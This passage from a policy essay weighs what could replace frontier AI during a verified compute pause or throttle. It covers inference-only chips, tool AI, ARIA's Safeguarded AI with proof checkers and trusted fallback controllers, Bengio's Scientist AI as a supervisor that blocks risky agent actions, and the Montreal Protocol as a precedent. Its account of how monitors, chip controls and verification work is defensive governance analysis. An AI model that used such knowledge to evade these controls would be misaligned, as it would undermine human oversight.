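- rerun enough answers to cut the capacity for hiding data in them to below 0.01 percent.

The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these thresholds.

William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who worked on the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that the tools are unfinished but that cheating on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. A country that tried to go beyond Astra would need to run even more chips while pretending to use them for something else.

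If rivals didn't trust the checks, they might have to switch off their old chips, which Barnett regards as a last resort. They would lose much less by doing so if they had a supply of inference-only chips, so there is a case for making some before any pause begins.

Krueger says governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If so, about 20,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted might escape. If each matched an H100 and ran at 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, they would need roughly two to five years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, but they rely on evidence available to outsiders. Fithian would also use sales and tax records. He argues that companies have a strong reason to report their chips to the tax authorities because it saves them a lot of tax.

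### Could the pause last a decade?

The researchers believe a hardwired pause could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose training Astra took 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough figure implied by past growth. If efficiency tripled every year for ten years, 16 H100s could then train an equally capable model in about six to thirteen months. If efficiency only doubled each year, doing so in the same time would take about 900 H100s. A ten-year pause is therefore much more plausible if it also slows research into better algorithms, as a shortage of training chips probably would.

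Fithian summarised the proposal in Mint with two Berkeley colleagues, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. They concede that leaders in the United States and China may lack the patience to keep cooperating. The pause could also fail without a thorough census of old chips, and inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. If regulators approved only a few models, their owners could become monopolists and overcharge everyone else. Holliday told Nautilus that the group studied only a pause that both countries want, provided each can verify that the other is complying.

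### Specialised tools

The Berkeley group would allow some research in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where people could still use training-capable chips for declared work. Researchers there could build what Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, calls "Tool AI". In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he says the greatest danger comes from systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. A tool lacks at least one of these properties. AlphaGo, for example, could beat the best human Go players but do nothing else.

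Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by building only tools. The world already has millions of scientists, and he would rather give them better instruments than replace them. He admits that curing every disease would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that even the best new treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global war or the collapse of society.

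His argument is fairly strong for science, since AlphaFold and similar models need far less compute than frontier language models. It is weaker for everyday work, because a model that predicts protein shapes can't help a company that has lost its coding assistant. Each specialised system also needs its own data and experts, so a government that wanted new systems during a throttle would have to commission them well in advance.

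It can also be hard to keep tools from becoming agents. Aguirre suggests combining several limited systems into a more capable whole that people can monitor and understand. But developers build today's AI agents in much the same way, by connecting a language model to a web browser, a code editor and a program that keeps giving it tasks. Whether the result is a tool depends on how many decisions people leave to it. Aguirre says "maybe" to the question of whether people can manage powerful tools. He thinks they probably can if the tools stay comparable to the best systems of early 2025, when he was writing, but frontier models have since become much better at hacking.

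### AI with stronger safety guarantees

For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants numerical guarantees, like the failure rates engineers calculate in other safety-critical fields. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to make such guarantees possible through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by the mathematician David Dalrymple. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, describes the general approach. Engineers would write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the AI acts and specify precisely what must not happen there. Before acting, the AI would have to supply a proof that its plan kept the probability of harm below an agreed limit. A separate program would check the proof, and a simpler, trusted controller would take over if the check failed.

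An electricity grid is a suitable place to try this. The AI might propose how much power each station should generate, and the checker would confirm that the chance of overloading a line stayed below, say, one in a million. The proof would cover only what was in the model, so if the engineers had left out the effect of hot weather on power lines, the plan might still fail in a heatwave.

An early worry was that such systems would deliver only a small share of the economic value of general AI. Engineers can write a good model of a power grid, but not of a lawsuit or a conversation with a patient. Andrew Dickson argued more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the physical world is too complicated for strong proofs about what an AI will do in it. Supporters can reply that AI could eventually write the models and proofs itself, which would make the method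 useful for more kinds of work.

Dalrymple has since focused more on what can be ready in time. In January 2026 he told the *Guardian* that people couldn't assume advanced AI systems were reliable, and that the science needed to make them reliable was unlikely to arrive in time given the economic pressure. He thought the next best thing was to control the systems and limit the harm they do.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-authored the 2024 paper, proposes another design with his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Doctors could ask it what might cause a disease. It could also supervise an AI agent by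 estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

A system that only answers questions can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. A user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action and ask again, making the system part of an agent. Its owners would have to control who could use it and for what.

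Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build a Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors, roughly what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute every five hours in 2026. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues tested an early version of the supervisor in a simulated game of chance in which some choices caused an explosion. But neither LawZero nor ARIA has shown a system that could take over the work people now give to general models.

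Both designs would probably need training compute too, so governments would have to set up the scientific preserves before a hardwired pause began.

### A slower route to superintelligence

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes replacing the race to superintelligence with a "verified slowdown" agreed by the major powers. Several companies in several countries would keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said development would then take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

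Governments would first verify that chips were only running models, not training them, and would allow verified training later. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the effort into the first stage. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder, but it lets some training continue. If nobody had worked out how to do this by the end of the first stage, governments would have to prolong the freeze on training or let developers train without proper checks.

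Plan A is designed to lead to more capable AI, so it passes the fourth test only if inspectors can see how fast everyone's AI is advancing. It also couldn't start on the day of an emergency, because it needs an agreement that the United States and China haven't begun to negotiate. Semafor compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed.

The plan's supporters suggest ways to gain time first. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. They call this estimate rough. Governments could spend the year negotiating. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United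 States is serious. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

### How industry replaced CFCs

Governments have restricted valuable products before substitutes were ready. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap and stable, in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

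| Use of CFCs | Main substitutes | When substitutes were available | When the limits applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Other propellants, pumps | Already on sale | US ban on most uses in 1978 |
| Cleaning electronics | Citrus-based solvents, later soldering that needed no cleaning | From about 1988 | First limits in 1989; production for most uses ended in rich countries by 1996 |
| Refrigerators, car air conditioners | HFC-134a | Commercial production from about 1990 | As for electronics |
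| Asthma inhalers | HFC propellants | From the mid-1990s | Exempt at first; US sales of the most common CFC type ended after 2008 |

Manufacturers had a substitute for CFCs in spray cans before the ban, but the rule covering refrigerators came before the substitute. The original Montreal Protocol required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs from 1989 and halve it by the end of the 1990s, although nobody yet sold HFC-134a, the substitute for refrigerators, on a commercial scale.

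DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new US rules seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could produce substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Without regulation, few customers would have chosen a substitute such as HFC-134a, which cost several times as much as the CFC it replaced. As substitutes became available, governments tightened the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end most CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to the start of 1996.

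People could keep using their old refrigerators while CFCs were phased out, and repair shops could service them with stored or recycled CFCs. Patients kept their inhalers until companies had tested new ones. A throttle that stopped training but left existing models running would similarly let people keep using the AI services they already had, whereas a sudden cut to all chips would take those services away.

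### What trade restrictions added

The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990, members could no longer import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could no longer export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that once enough countries had joined, these restrictions made joining the better choice for the rest, because a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992.

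Members had good reason to carry out this threat, since doing so cost them little and protected their own manufacturers from competitors that still used cheap CFCs. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, under a 1990 agreement, money to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

An AI agreement could copy both parts. Its members could sell inference-only chips and AI services to one another, help poorer members pay for them, and refuse to sell training-capable chips or the machines that make them to anyone else. This might persuade a country that depends on imports to join. It would have less effect on the United States or China, which have their own large markets and AI companies. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were never needed to bring in the largest producers, because the United States and the European Community had signed at the beginning.

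### Where the comparison fails

HFC-134a cools a refrigerator as well as the CFC it replaced, but an existing AI model can't do everything that a much better one could. Countries also gained no military advantage by making more CFCs than their rivals, as they might by building better AI. A government might therefore keep an AI agreement less faithfully than it kept the Montreal Protocol, even if the substitute were excellent.

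Cheating on the CFC ban was also easier to detect because the chemicals escape into the air. In 2018, scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years despite the ban, and a year later another team traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such evidence in the atmosphere and might take only months.

Companies' interests differ too. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the replacements. Nvidia might be in a similar position if it could sell inference-only chips in large numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic would find the change much harder, because investors expect them to keep producing better models.

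HFC-134a also proved a poor long-term substitute. It doesn't damage the ozone layer, but it warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back the whole HFC family. Regulators who approve an AI model for years of use could likewise miss a danger they weren't testing for. If the model's weights were permanently built into the chips, replacing the model would mean replacing the chips.

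### What is ready, and whether to prepare more

| Candidate | Status in December 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Wider use of existing models | Available now | Needs chips that a near-total throttle would remove |
| Inference-only chips | Demonstrated with a small model | Frontier-scale designs, and control of old chips |
| Specialised tools | Available for some scientific tasks | Don't replace general assistants |
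| Safeguarded AI and Scientist AI | Research | No general system ready for wide use |
| Plan A | Proposal | Needs an agreement between the United States and China |

A government could stop training today and still leave the public with a working substitute, but it has no comparable substitute for a near-total throttle. The quickest remedy would be to choose some older models, store them on protected chips and practise running essential services, such as hospital software, on that reserve. Officials would need to agree in advance who could use the reserve and keep it too small for a large training run.

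Advocates of a throttle might reasonably worry that preparing a substitute will give developers an excuse for delay. If officials promised to throttle only when a substitute was ready, a developer that opposed the throttle would have little reason to help build one. It could keep asking for more time, and the world would become more dependent on AI in the meantime. DuPont's experience suggests that companies put more effort into substitutes when they expect a rule.

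A very good substitute could also make a throttle seem unnecessary. If existing models and specialised tools supplied most of what people wanted, the case for restraint would be stronger, and a government might reasonably limit training straight away instead of keeping a throttle in reserve until a disaster.

A substitute strengthens the case for a throttle, as long as the law doesn't require the substitute to be ready before officials can order the throttle. Legislators could set a date by which data centres must be able to run essential services on the reserve, and let officials order a throttle sooner if the danger is great enough. Developers would then have a reason to help prepare the reserve, since their customers would lose more if a throttle came before it was ready.
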